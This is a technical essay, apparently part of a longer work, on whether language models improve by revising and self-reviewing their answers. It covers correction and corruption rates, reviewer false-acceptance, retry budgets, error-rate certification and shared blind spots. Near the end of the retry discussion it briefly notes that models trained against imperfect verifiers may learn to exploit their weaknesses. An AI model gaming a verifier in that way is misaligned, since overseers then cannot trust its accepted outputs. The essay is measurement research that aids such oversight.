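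Huang and colleagues also found that an incomplete original prompt can make revision seem more helpful than it is. On a constrained writing task from Self-Refine, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When the original prompt included the full requirements, the first drafts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

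GPT-4's totals are consistent with a wide range of correction rates, as Reitich shows. A net loss of eight means that corruptions exceeded corrections by eight. Since only nine answers were wrong at the start, GPT-4 corrected between 0 and 9 answers and corrupted between 8 and 17. Its corruption rate was therefore between 4% and 9%, but its correction rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 may have been excellent at correcting its errors and still have lost accuracy, because it had so few to correct.

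Reitich counted both kinds of change in experiments. In one, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions. This tested outside help rather than self-revision, but the changes are counted the same way.

| Model solving again | Whose solutions it read | Right before | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 419 | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 337 |
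| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 173 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 426 |

Llama 3.2 spoiled more right answers than it had wrong ones to correct, so its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected every wrong answer. The same correction rate (c = 0.40) and rate of spoiling right answers (γ = 0.27) would have raised the accuracy of any model that started below 59%. Both rates changed when the roles changed, so neither is a fixed property of a model.

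Extra material in the prompt can also do damage. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write programs for 960 short Python tasks and then revise the 357 that passed their unit tests. Revision broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written to help with the task, revision broke 100. The test included only passing programs, so it can't show whether the help was useful overall. Revision with the help would increase the number of passing programs only if it also fixed more than 100 of the 603 failing ones, or about 17%. Without the help, it would have to fix more than 28, or about 5%.

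### Which tasks benefit

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested one round of unaided revision with five models on several kinds of task. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. Finding one can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the formula clause by clause. BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE, a set of expert-level questions, are much harder to check in this way. Stav and colleagues report each kind of change as a share of all questions. Dividing by the number of answers that were wrong or right at the start gives c and γ:

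| Model and task | Before | After | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (multiple choice) | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple choice) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE (multiple choice) | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

The last row shows why a gain is not always evidence of successful review. DeepSeek V3.1 abandoned most of its correct answers and still improved because it had so few of them. A model that discarded its answers and guessed again could produce much the same pattern.

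Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each type of task in BBEH. Types rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision on average (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 revised for the sake of revising in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

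Self-revision does best on tasks like SAT, where checking is mechanical, but an ordinary program can usually do that checking without error.

### Newer models, and models trained to revise

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and some newer models have gained from revising their answers. Liu and Meng tested seven models on mathematics and commonsense questions. With repeated revision, o3-mini gained 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, while o4-mini's accuracy did not change and GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained a little on both BBEH sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained on very hard questions, as the first section described.

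Results for open-weight models are similarly mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran one round of revision in 82 combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy fell in 39 of them. The largest gains came from low starting scores. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its starting score is far below what it usually achieves on this benchmark, so some of the "corrections" may have repaired unreadable or cut-off answers rather than bad reasoning. In Liu and Meng's study, models avoided losses only if their corruption rate was below about 0.5%. That limit makes sense for models that are already right nearly every time, but the Llama result shows that it doesn't apply to all models.

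The wording of the request matters a lot. When Liu and Meng changed the prompt to require GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising it, the corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. In Zhang's tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, five instructions all lowered the average accuracy of 11 models. The neutral request to double-check did the least harm, and pressing the models to change their answers did more.

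Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, compared several methods on puzzles and competition mathematics. One round of Self-Refine lowered the mean accuracy of o3-mini from 73% to 70% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 61%. Their own method, in which the model restates the problem in general terms before solving it again, raised accuracy to 78% and 72% respectively. The benchmarks are small, and their method is closer to a fresh attempt than to a review.

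Reasoning models like these two work through a problem at length and often check their work before giving a first answer. This raises p and leaves fewer errors for a separate revision to fix. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction. If so, c falls while the multiplier in the break-even condition rises.

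Models seem to have more trouble finding errors than fixing them. On *RefineBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points when it revised without guidance. When the feedback stated what was missing, the strongest models came close to a perfect score within five turns. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program listed every remaining violation of simple rules, such as an exact word count. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but the weakest of the 19 models did so in only 17.4%. Correcting a word count is much easier than correcting a proof, so these figures show what exact feedback can achieve on easy repairs.

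Models can be trained to revise their answers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, found no convincing success from prompting alone except on unusually suitable tasks, but concluded that large-scale fine-tuning makes self-correction possible. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that earn a reward. If the reward depends on the revised answer, training encourages the model to correct wrong answers and discourages it from corrupting right ones. Training can also succeed by teaching the model to get the first answer right and leave it alone, which improves accuracy without raising c.

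*Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this approach with two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. When a first attempt fails, the model writes a review of what went wrong and tries again, and training rewards useful reviews. Both models did better on GSM8K than with standard reinforcement learning. But the models review an attempt only after the training environment has detected a failure, so the result does not show that they can tell unaided when they are wrong, or that they would leave right answers alone.

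The older pessimism about unaided revision is therefore too strong as a general claim. Some models now improve when they revise unaided, and they improve a lot on easily checked tasks. Pessimism is still a sensible default for a strong model on ordinary reasoning questions, where gains are typically a point or two and a badly worded prompt can turn them into losses. None of these tests of unaided revision covers the newest models of late 2026, so anyone using those models would have to measure the effect themselves.

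### Measuring the two rates

The measurement needs a set of tasks with known answers, or some other fixed rule for marking an output right or wrong. For each task, one records whether the draft was right before the revision and whether it was right afterwards, using the same rule both times. Zhang's counts for Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ show the calculation:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
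| **Right before** | 2,762 | 159 |
| **Wrong before** | 122 | 227 |

The corruption rate is 159 out of 2,921, or 5.4%, and the correction rate is 122 out of 349, or 35%. These are close to the rates in the worked example above, and they give a limit of 86.5%. The model started above that limit, at 89.3%, so revision lowered its accuracy by about one point.

Totals alone would hide much of this. In another of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision. The total would have been the same if revision had corrected a hundred wrong answers and spoiled a hundred right ones. The paired records show that no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because the procedure kept the original unless the model's output clearly called for a change.

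Estimating c for an accurate model takes a large sample, because only the wrong answers count. If a model is right on 190 of 200 tasks, the estimate rests on ten wrong answers. If revision corrects three of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Collecting more wrong drafts narrows this range without biasing the estimate, provided the drafts are typical of the model's errors. A reviewer that only passes or rejects drafts has different error rates, which the next section covers.

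Rates measured on one mix of tasks can also fail on another. Take a model with these invented figures:

| Tasks | p | c | γ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 2% | +4.2 points |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 20% | −5.0 points |

On a test set with 80% easy tasks, the overall rates are c = 32% and γ = 4.2%, and revision raises accuracy by 2.4 points. Suppose the model is then used on a mix with 80% hard tasks, where its initial accuracy is 58%. The overall rates predict that revision will raise accuracy by 11 points, but it lowers it by 3.

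Reitich found a milder form of the same effect with Mistral reading Llama 3.2's solutions. Rates from two batches of arithmetic problems predicted the accuracy on a third batch to within 0.8 points on average, as long as the mix of difficulty levels stayed the same. When the third batch contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. Such levels are harder to define for real tasks, and on GSM8K, the rates differed only slightly with features like question length.

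A finer approach is to decide question by question whether to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict whether revision would help, using the first answer and signs such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on a causal reasoning benchmark, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every classifier was tested on fresh examples.

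### Keeping the best draft

A loop that stores all its drafts can return an earlier one if a revision makes the output worse, but only if there is a way to tell which draft is better.

Take one revision with p = 0.90, c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05. Both drafts are right in 85.5% of cases, and exactly one is right in 7.5% (4.5% where the revision spoiled a right answer and 3% where it repaired a wrong one). If a selector picks the right draft in a share s of those cases, the final accuracy is

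0.855 + 0.075s.

A perfect selector reaches 93%. Choosing at random gives 89.3%, which is worse than the 90% from never revising. To beat 90%, the selector has to be right in more than 60% of the cases where exactly one draft is correct. In general, its success rate in those cases, s, has to exceed pγ/(pγ + (1 − p)c), so the selector needs to be better when corruptions outnumber corrections.

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) uses the model's own signals to choose between drafts. It estimates how serious a draft's errors are from the agreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence, and a check of each reasoning step. If the estimate gets clearly worse after a revision, the system goes back to the earlier draft. With GPT-4, it scored 79.8% on 440 reasoning tasks, compared with 77.1% without this step. The signals evidently carried some information, though Wu and colleagues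 built the tasks around the kinds of error the system looks for.

Another of Reitich's experiments shows how a selector can appear to compare drafts without doing so. Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers to each of 200 GSM8K questions. The original answer always came first, and the model chose it 79% of the time. When Reitich shuffled the answers, the model still chose whichever came first 67.5% of the time, but chose the original only 28% of the time. On 28 questions, the original was wrong and at least one alternative was right. The model chose a right answer to 13 of these with the original first and to 18 after the shuffle.

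## Measuring how often an accepted answer is correct

The correction and corruption rates describe how revision changes drafts, but the user of a review loop sees only the final answer and the label "accepted". How often an accepted answer is correct depends on three rates: the share p of drafts that are correct, the share a of correct drafts that the reviewer accepts (the true acceptance rate), and the share f of wrong drafts that it accepts (the false acceptance rate).

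### What a pass is worth

Out of 1,000 drafts, 1,000p are right, and the reviewer passes 1,000pa of them. It also passes 1,000(1 − p)f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

A sound checker has f = 0, which makes the share 100% for any author who sometimes succeeds. As soon as f is above zero, the share depends on p, so the same reviewer's pass can mean very different things on easy and hard tasks. The table shows this for a = 0.90 and f = 0.39, which are close to rates measured in real agents:

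| Drafts that are right (p) | 5% | 32% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed drafts that are right | 11% | 52% | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Rejected drafts that are wrong | 99% | 93% | 86% | 60% | 24% |

A rejection from this reviewer is stronger evidence than a pass. A pass multiplies the odds that the draft is right by a/f, or 2.3, while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is wrong by (1 − f)/(1 − a), or 6.1. This is probably because a reviewer who reports an error can usually point to it, while one who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. For example, if the faulty bubble sort hangs on [2, 2], the reviewer knows it is wrong, but the error may still be there if it sorts [3, 1, 2] correctly. Even so, when 95% of drafts are already right, three quarters of this reviewer's rejections are false alarms.

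A low false acceptance rate, f, is not enough, because the share of accepted answers that are right depends on the ratio of a, the acceptance rate for right answers, to f. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested a reviewer on stored answers by Llama 3.1 8B to hard questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The reviewer was a reward model, a model trained to score answers, with its cutoff set to accept only 5% of wrong answers. It also accepted only about 5% of right answers. With two attempts per question on average, the procedure delivered a right answer to 1.0% of the questions and a wrong one to 7.8%. About 11% of the accepted answers were right, which is no better than the 12% for an average draft.

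### Ten agents that check their own work

Measuring a and f requires knowing whether a draft was right when the reviewer judged it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) established this for ten terminal agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a command line. The agents ranged from a small Qwen model to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and each attempted each of the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times.

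Three language models read the recording of each run. They marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution and classified what its next checks showed. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official evaluator on the result. Of the 2,549 replays, 98% gave a valid verdict. Averaged over the ten agents, the results were:

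| | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% | 98.1–100% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Right solutions that passed the check | 90.3% | 86.8–93.1% |
| Error reports that were justified | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |

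The agents rarely skipped the check, and they were usually right when they reported an error. But they missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and a solution that passed was about as likely to be wrong as right. This is consistent with the acceptance formula. On average, 31.9% of first solutions were right, and at that rate, with a = 0.90 and f = 0.39, the formula gives a 52% chance that an accepted solution is right.

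The individual agents show how much p matters:

| Agent | First solution right | Errors detected | Passed solutions that were right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 77.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B detected a larger share of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, but a solution that GPT-5.5 accepted was more than twice as likely to be correct, because GPT-5.5 had four times as many correct solutions before review. The errors GPT-5.5 did make were probably also harder to detect. Ranking these agents by the share of errors they catch would put them in the wrong order for a user who relies on accepted solutions.

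The 51.5% figure applies to the first complete solution at its first check, and the agents usually kept working after that. By the end of the run, average accuracy had risen from 31.9% to 57.3%, a gain of 25 points. Multiplying each agent's share of wrong first solutions by its detection and repair rates gives an average gain of about 19 points from errors that the first check exposed. Most of the rest presumably came from later work on solutions that had passed their first check. Checking and repairing was therefore clearly worthwhile for these agents, even though passing a single check was weak evidence that a solution was correct.

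Training can improve self-review. Luo and colleagues had three Qwen models write first solutions, had a stronger model check and repair them, and then trained the Qwen models on those checks and repairs. Final accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points, partly because the first solutions also improved.

There are reasons for caution about the exact rates. On 20 recordings that people had also labelled, the three models that read the recordings were right between 77% and 87% of the time. All the agents ran in the same software framework, and the tasks are hard, which lowers p. However, these agents could run their programs and look at the results, an advantage over a reviewer that only reads. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) calculated the error rates of eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right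 answers and 51% of the wrong ones.

### Retrying until the reviewer accepts

A loop with a budget of T gives the reviewer up to T chances to accept a wrong draft. Suppose the drafts are independent and the task is hard, with p = 0.05, while a and f stay at 0.90 and 0.39. In each round, the reviewer accepts a right draft with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and a wrong one with probability 0.95 × 0.39 = 0.3705. Otherwise, it rejects the draft and the loop tries again.

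| Budget T | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 4.5% | 7.1% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 37.1% | 58.7% | 83.1% | 88.8% |
| Budget spent | 58.5% | 34.2% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

Going from one round to five raises the chance that the loop accepts a wrong answer from 37% to 83%. The share of accepted answers that are right stays the same, because each round is an independent attempt with the same odds. The extra rounds only replace reports of failure with accepted answers, eight or nine out of ten of which are wrong.

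Iyengar gives the general formula. Let s = pa + (1 − p)f be the chance that a round ends in acceptance. The chance that the loop delivers a right answer within T rounds is

[pa/s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᵀ].

The first factor is the share from the acceptance formula. The second is the chance that the loop accepts an answer, which approaches 1 as T grows. Iyengar calls the first factor the precision ceiling because no number of attempts can raise the result above it.

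False acceptances also reduce how often the loop delivers a right answer. With a sound checker that passes 90% of right drafts, five rounds would deliver a right answer 20.6% of the time and never a wrong one. With the fallible reviewer, the loop delivers a right answer only 10.1% of the time, because the reviewer often accepts a wrong draft and ends the run before a right one appears.

The picture gets worse when a loop handles tasks of mixed difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are hard (p = 0.05) and half are easy (p = 0.80). The reviewer accepts most of the easy ones in the first round, so the later rounds consist mainly of hard tasks:

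| Round in which the loop accepts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers that are right | 63% | 43% | 26% |

An answer accepted in round 3 therefore deserves less trust than one accepted in round 1, so a loop should report the round along with the verdict.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the share of wrong programs among those that passed review rose with the number of attempts. They had models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, used the benchmark's own tests as the reviewer, and then ran the programs that passed on a much larger set of tests. Some weaker models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt even with unlimited retries, because too many of their programs that passed were wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same trend in mathematics. Human experts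 re-marked solutions that an automatic check had passed, and the share of wrong ones was higher for problems that had needed more attempts.

The break-even threshold in SV-COMP's scoring can be generalized to any penalty. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong accepted answer loses C, another round raises the expected score only if more than C/(1 + C) of the answers newly accepted in it are right. For C = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the loop with mixed tasks should stop after one round. For C = 4 it is 80%, so the same loop should not run at all. In the HumanEval experiment, Stroebl and colleagues found that with C = 4 the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models, even if computation were free. When C was high enough, it was zero.

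As models get stronger, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, f, can rise while the share of passing programs that are wrong falls. Iyengar measured the first share on the HumanEval tests and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for programs by the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the second share, which also depends on p, and found that it is higher for weaker models. The two results are compatible because a strong model's wrong programs, though more likely to pass, are few compared with its correct ones.

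A measured f therefore applies only to a particular pair of author and reviewer, and has to be measured again if the author changes. For reviewers that give a score, Iyengar found that resetting the cutoff for each author removed most of the difference between a stronger and a weaker author. This adjustment isn't possible with tests that only pass or fail, because they have no cutoff.

Even when f is low, the chance of accepting a wrong answer grows with the number of attempts. Bae simulated loops with an average of 16 attempts per problem and a false acceptance rate of 5%. At that rate, a problem the model can never solve has a 56% chance of a false acceptance within 16 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and most such problems in the simulation ended with an accepted wrong answer.

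All these calculations assume independent drafts, but a review loop revises each draft using the reviewer's comments. Good comments can raise p from round to round, and something like that must have happened in the terminal agents. Comments can also lead the author to remove what the reviewer objected to while leaving the real error in place, and then later passes are worth even less. A loop's designer can't tell which effect is larger without measuring the loop's final output.

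### From a sample to a guarantee

Measuring how often an accepted answer is correct is simple in principle. An evaluator runs the loop on typical tasks with the budget it will have in use, draws a random sample of the accepted answers, and has each one marked by something more reliable than the reviewer. This doesn't require estimates of p, a or f.

Suppose that n sampled answers turn out to contain no error. If the true error rate among accepted answers is e, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

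e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so one can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Thirty clean answers support a limit of 10%, 300 support 1%, and 3,000 support 0.1%.

A sample with a few errors still gives a limit, but a higher one. The exact version of the calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, finds the error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors drops to 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, one needs:

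| Errors found in the sample | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers to mark | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

These numbers count accepted answers. A loop that accepts 40% of its tasks needs about 750 tasks to produce 300 of them.

The sample size and the version of the loop both have to be fixed in advance. A developer who tries 20 versions, each with an error rate of exactly 1%, has a 63% chance that at least one of them gets through its own 300 answers without an error. Presenting that version alone would be misleading. To avoid this, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among the versions, or test the chosen version on a new sample. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses the first method for ten possible cutoffs for accepting an answer. To show an error rate below 10% with 90% confidence, a single cutoff would need 22 accepted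 answers without an error. Ten cutoffs share the 10% chance of a mistake, so each is allowed 1% and needs 44.

### Letting the loop abstain

If the measured error rate is too high, the loop can accept fewer answers. Many reviewers can score how uncertain an answer is, so the loop can accept only answers that score below a cutoff and abstain on the rest. For the user, an abstention is equivalent to the loop honestly reporting that it has spent its budget.

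A score that ranks answers well does not by itself certify any error rate, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Someone has to choose the cutoff using answers of known quality. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing it that comes with a proof. Chen and Li apply it to mathematics problems as follows:

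1. Run the system once on n problems with known answers.
2. List the wrong answers in order, starting with the one that has the lowest uncertainty score.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the target error rate and round down to get j. Use the score of the j-th wrong answer as the cutoff, and accept only answers with a strictly lower score.

With n = 300 and a target of 6.5%, 301 × 0.065 is 19.6, so j = 19 and at most 18 of the wrong answers in the labelled set are accepted.

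The proof assumes only that the new problem is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 problems was equally likely. If the system gives a wrong answer to the new problem and accepts it, then fewer than j wrong answers in the labelled set have a lower score. The new answer is therefore among the j lowest-scoring wrong answers to all n + 1 problems. That group has at most j problems, and the new problem is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the chance that the system gives a wrong answer and accepts it is at most j/(n + 1). Here that is 19/301, or 6.3%. The bound holds even if the model or the score is poor, though a poor score makes the system reject more right answers.

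Chen and Li tested the method with Qwen3-8B under a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem. They first trained the model to finish within the limit and then measured how surprising its most unexpected tokens were in the written answer, using this as the uncertainty score. On 300 test problems from Omni-MATH, a set of hard competition problems, the results were:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
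| Accept every finished answer | 29.3% | 30.3% | 40.4% |
| Accept only below the cutoff | 16.7% | 5.8% | 77.5% |

Wrong answers fell from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, within the target of 6.5%, but the number of right answers also fell by more than two fifths.

The 6.5% target, like the percentages in the table, is a share of all problems, including those the system declined to answer. The system accepted answers to 22.5% of problems, and the accepted answer was wrong for 5.8% of problems, so about 26% of accepted answers were wrong. That is half the previous rate but four times the 6.5% a reader might expect from the target. The guarantee is also an average over many calibration sets, so any one system can miss the target. The measured rate was within the target in 28 of 36 combinations of model, token limit and target.

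A user who acts on accepted answers needs a limit on the error rate among those answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) chooses its cutoff by applying a bound such as Clopper–Pearson to the accepted answers in the labelled set, so that the error rate among future accepted answers stays below the target with high probability. This extends the 3/n reasoning to samples that contain errors, but the guarantee is much harder to satisfy. Chen and Li sought this kind of guarantee on Omni-MATH and obtained it in 3 of 72 cases, all with a permitted error rate of 30%.

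Part of the difficulty is arithmetic that no method can avoid. Suppose that a share w of all answers is wrong and the system wants an error rate of at most r among those it accepts. In the best case, every answer it withholds is wrong. If it withholds a share h, then w ≤ h + r(1 − h), which gives

h ≥ (w − r)/(1 − r).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) proposes, before trying to certify anything, calculating the smallest share of results that must be withheld to reach a target error rate. The terminal agents got 42.7% of their tasks wrong on average. To get the error rate among accepted answers down to 10%, such an agent would have to withhold at least 36% of its results if its reviewer ranked them perfectly, and more with a real reviewer.

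Kotte also searched for certifiable cutoffs in 716 combinations of models, datasets, uncertainty scores and targets, for tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. The most successful method found a certifiable cutoff for 80 combinations, and none of those 80 exceeded its target on test data from the same dataset. For many tasks, no cutoff can be certified until the model makes fewer errors.

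Some systems abstain without any guarantee. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends an answer against another model's questions, and the system reports the answer as reliable only if the questioner accepts it and the defender has never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and Claude Haiku 4.5 questioning, 77% of the answers on the hardest part of GPQA met this condition, and 84.2% of those were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, some weaker pairs of models accepted right and wrong answers at about the same rate, or accepted wrong ones at a higher rate. Users would not have noticed this without labelled answers from that benchmark.

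### When the guarantee holds

Every limit in the last two sections assumes that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Kotte chose a cutoff on one dataset and used it on another for the same kind of task, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Chen and Li saw a similar failure with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, which made so few errors on the first set of problems that the method accepted every finished answer. On Omni-MATH, the same rule let through wrong answers to 9.8% of the problems with the shorter token limit and 12.8% with the longer one, against a target of 6.5%. A team that measures its loop on a public benchmark and then uses it on customers' requests has no guarantee for those requests. It needs a random sample of them, and a new sample when the requests change.

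The labels also have to be reliable and come from outside the loop. Suppose the person or program marking the sample notices only 61% of errors, like the average terminal agent. A clean sample of 300 then supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 3/(0.61 × 300), or 1.6%, instead of 1%. This assumes that the marker overlooks errors at random. If it overlooks the same errors as the reviewer, which is likely when both are the same model, the sample will look clean at any error rate, because the errors in accepted answers are the ones the reviewer missed.

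Finally, the guarantee holds only if nobody optimizes the author against the reviewer after the measurement. If developers adjust the prompts until more answers pass, or train the author with the reviewer's approval as the reward, they favor whatever answers the reviewer accepts, including wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses. The false acceptance rate can then rise even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Revision inside the loop is a mild form of the same pressure, but the guarantee still holds if the sample consists of the loop's final accepted answers, because the measured rate already includes the effect of revision. A loop with a larger budget, a new model or a new prompt is a different loop and needs a new sample.

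Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the overall error rate. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a loop that accepts 10,000 answers delivers about 100 wrong ones, and the certificate doesn't identify which. The errors will also be spread unevenly. In the example with mixed tasks, 90% of the accepted answers to easy tasks were right but only 11% of those to hard tasks, so a user with mostly hard tasks would see accuracy close to 11% whatever the overall rate. Someone about to rely on a particular sorting function will learn more from running it on [2, 2] than from the record of the loop that wrote it.

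## Choosing a reviewer that does not repeat the author's mistakes

On their first check, the terminal agents in the previous section missed nearly 40% of their own wrong solutions. One remedy is to review each answer several times and accept it only if every review passes it. This works well only if later reviews can catch errors that earlier ones missed.

### Why repeated reviews disappoint

Suppose that each review misses 40% of wrong answers, independently of the other reviews. A wrong answer gets through five reviews only if all five miss it, so the share that survives is

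0.4⁵ = 0.0102, or about 1%.

Now suppose that 20% of wrong answers fall in a shared blind spot, a class of errors that the author makes and the reviewer cannot see, however often it looks. The reviewer misses each of the other wrong answers a quarter of the time. A single review still misses

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40,

but the share that survives five reviews is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25⁵ = 0.2008, or 20.1%.

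If b is the share of errors in the blind spot and m is the chance that a review misses any other given error, the share that survives k reviews is b + (1 − b)mᵏ. Additional reviews quickly shrink the second term but do not reduce b.

| Number of reviews | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survive, independent reviews | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| Errors that survive, 20% blind spot | 40% | 25% | 21.3% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

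Extra reviews also reject more right answers. If each review independently passes 90% of them, only 59% pass all five. If the reviews also miss errors independently, five passes multiply the odds that an answer is right by 0.59/0.0102, or 58. With the blind spot, they multiply the odds by 0.59/0.2008, or 2.9, compared with 2.25 for a single pass. In that case, the four additional reviews reject about a third of the right answers and add very little confidence in the rest.

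The two cases give the same results after one review, so we can't distinguish them by measuring the reviewer's error rate. We can distinguish them with a second review, which catches 60% of the remaining errors if the reviews are independent but only 37.5% (15 of every 40) with the blind spot.

### Two general arguments

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, derives a limit on repeated self-review from information theory. Let T record whether the output is correct, G the output itself, S the reviewer's verdict, and Z a hidden variable that describes the failures the author and reviewer share. The mutual information I(T; S | G) measures, in bits, how much the verdict reduces one's uncertainty about correctness once one has the output. The argument assumes that, for a given G and Z, the verdict carries no further information about correctness. Then

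I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G).

The proof expands the information that S and Z jointly carry about T in two ways:

I(T; S, Z | G) = I(T; Z | G) + I(T; S | G, Z) = I(T; S | G) + I(T; Z | G, S).

By assumption, I(T; S | G, Z) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(T; S | G) is at most I(T; Z | G). The same proof works for k rounds of review, with the list of verdicts S₁, …, Sₖ in place of S, if the assumption holds for the whole list.

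In the blind-spot example, let Z record whether the draft contains an error the reviewer can detect. The assumption holds because the reviewer treats a draft with only undetectable errors the same as a correct one. Suppose half the drafts are correct, the reviewer never rejects a correct one, and the draft's text gives no other clue. Determining whether a draft is correct then takes 1 bit of information. One review supplies 0.40 bits and five supply 0.609, just under the bound of 0.610. Five independent reviews would supply 0.96 bits.

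The example has a definite bound only because it stipulates the blind spot. Brilliant acknowledges that the bound is meaningless unless someone fixes Z in advance, for instance as an existing list of 17 common error types. Otherwise Z could be correctness itself, and the bound would allow the review to reveal everything. Even a well-defined bound may be high. The assumption also fails for a reviewer that can check correctness independently, such as by running the program. The theorem therefore explains how repeated review can stall, but it doesn't prove that any particular model's reviews will.

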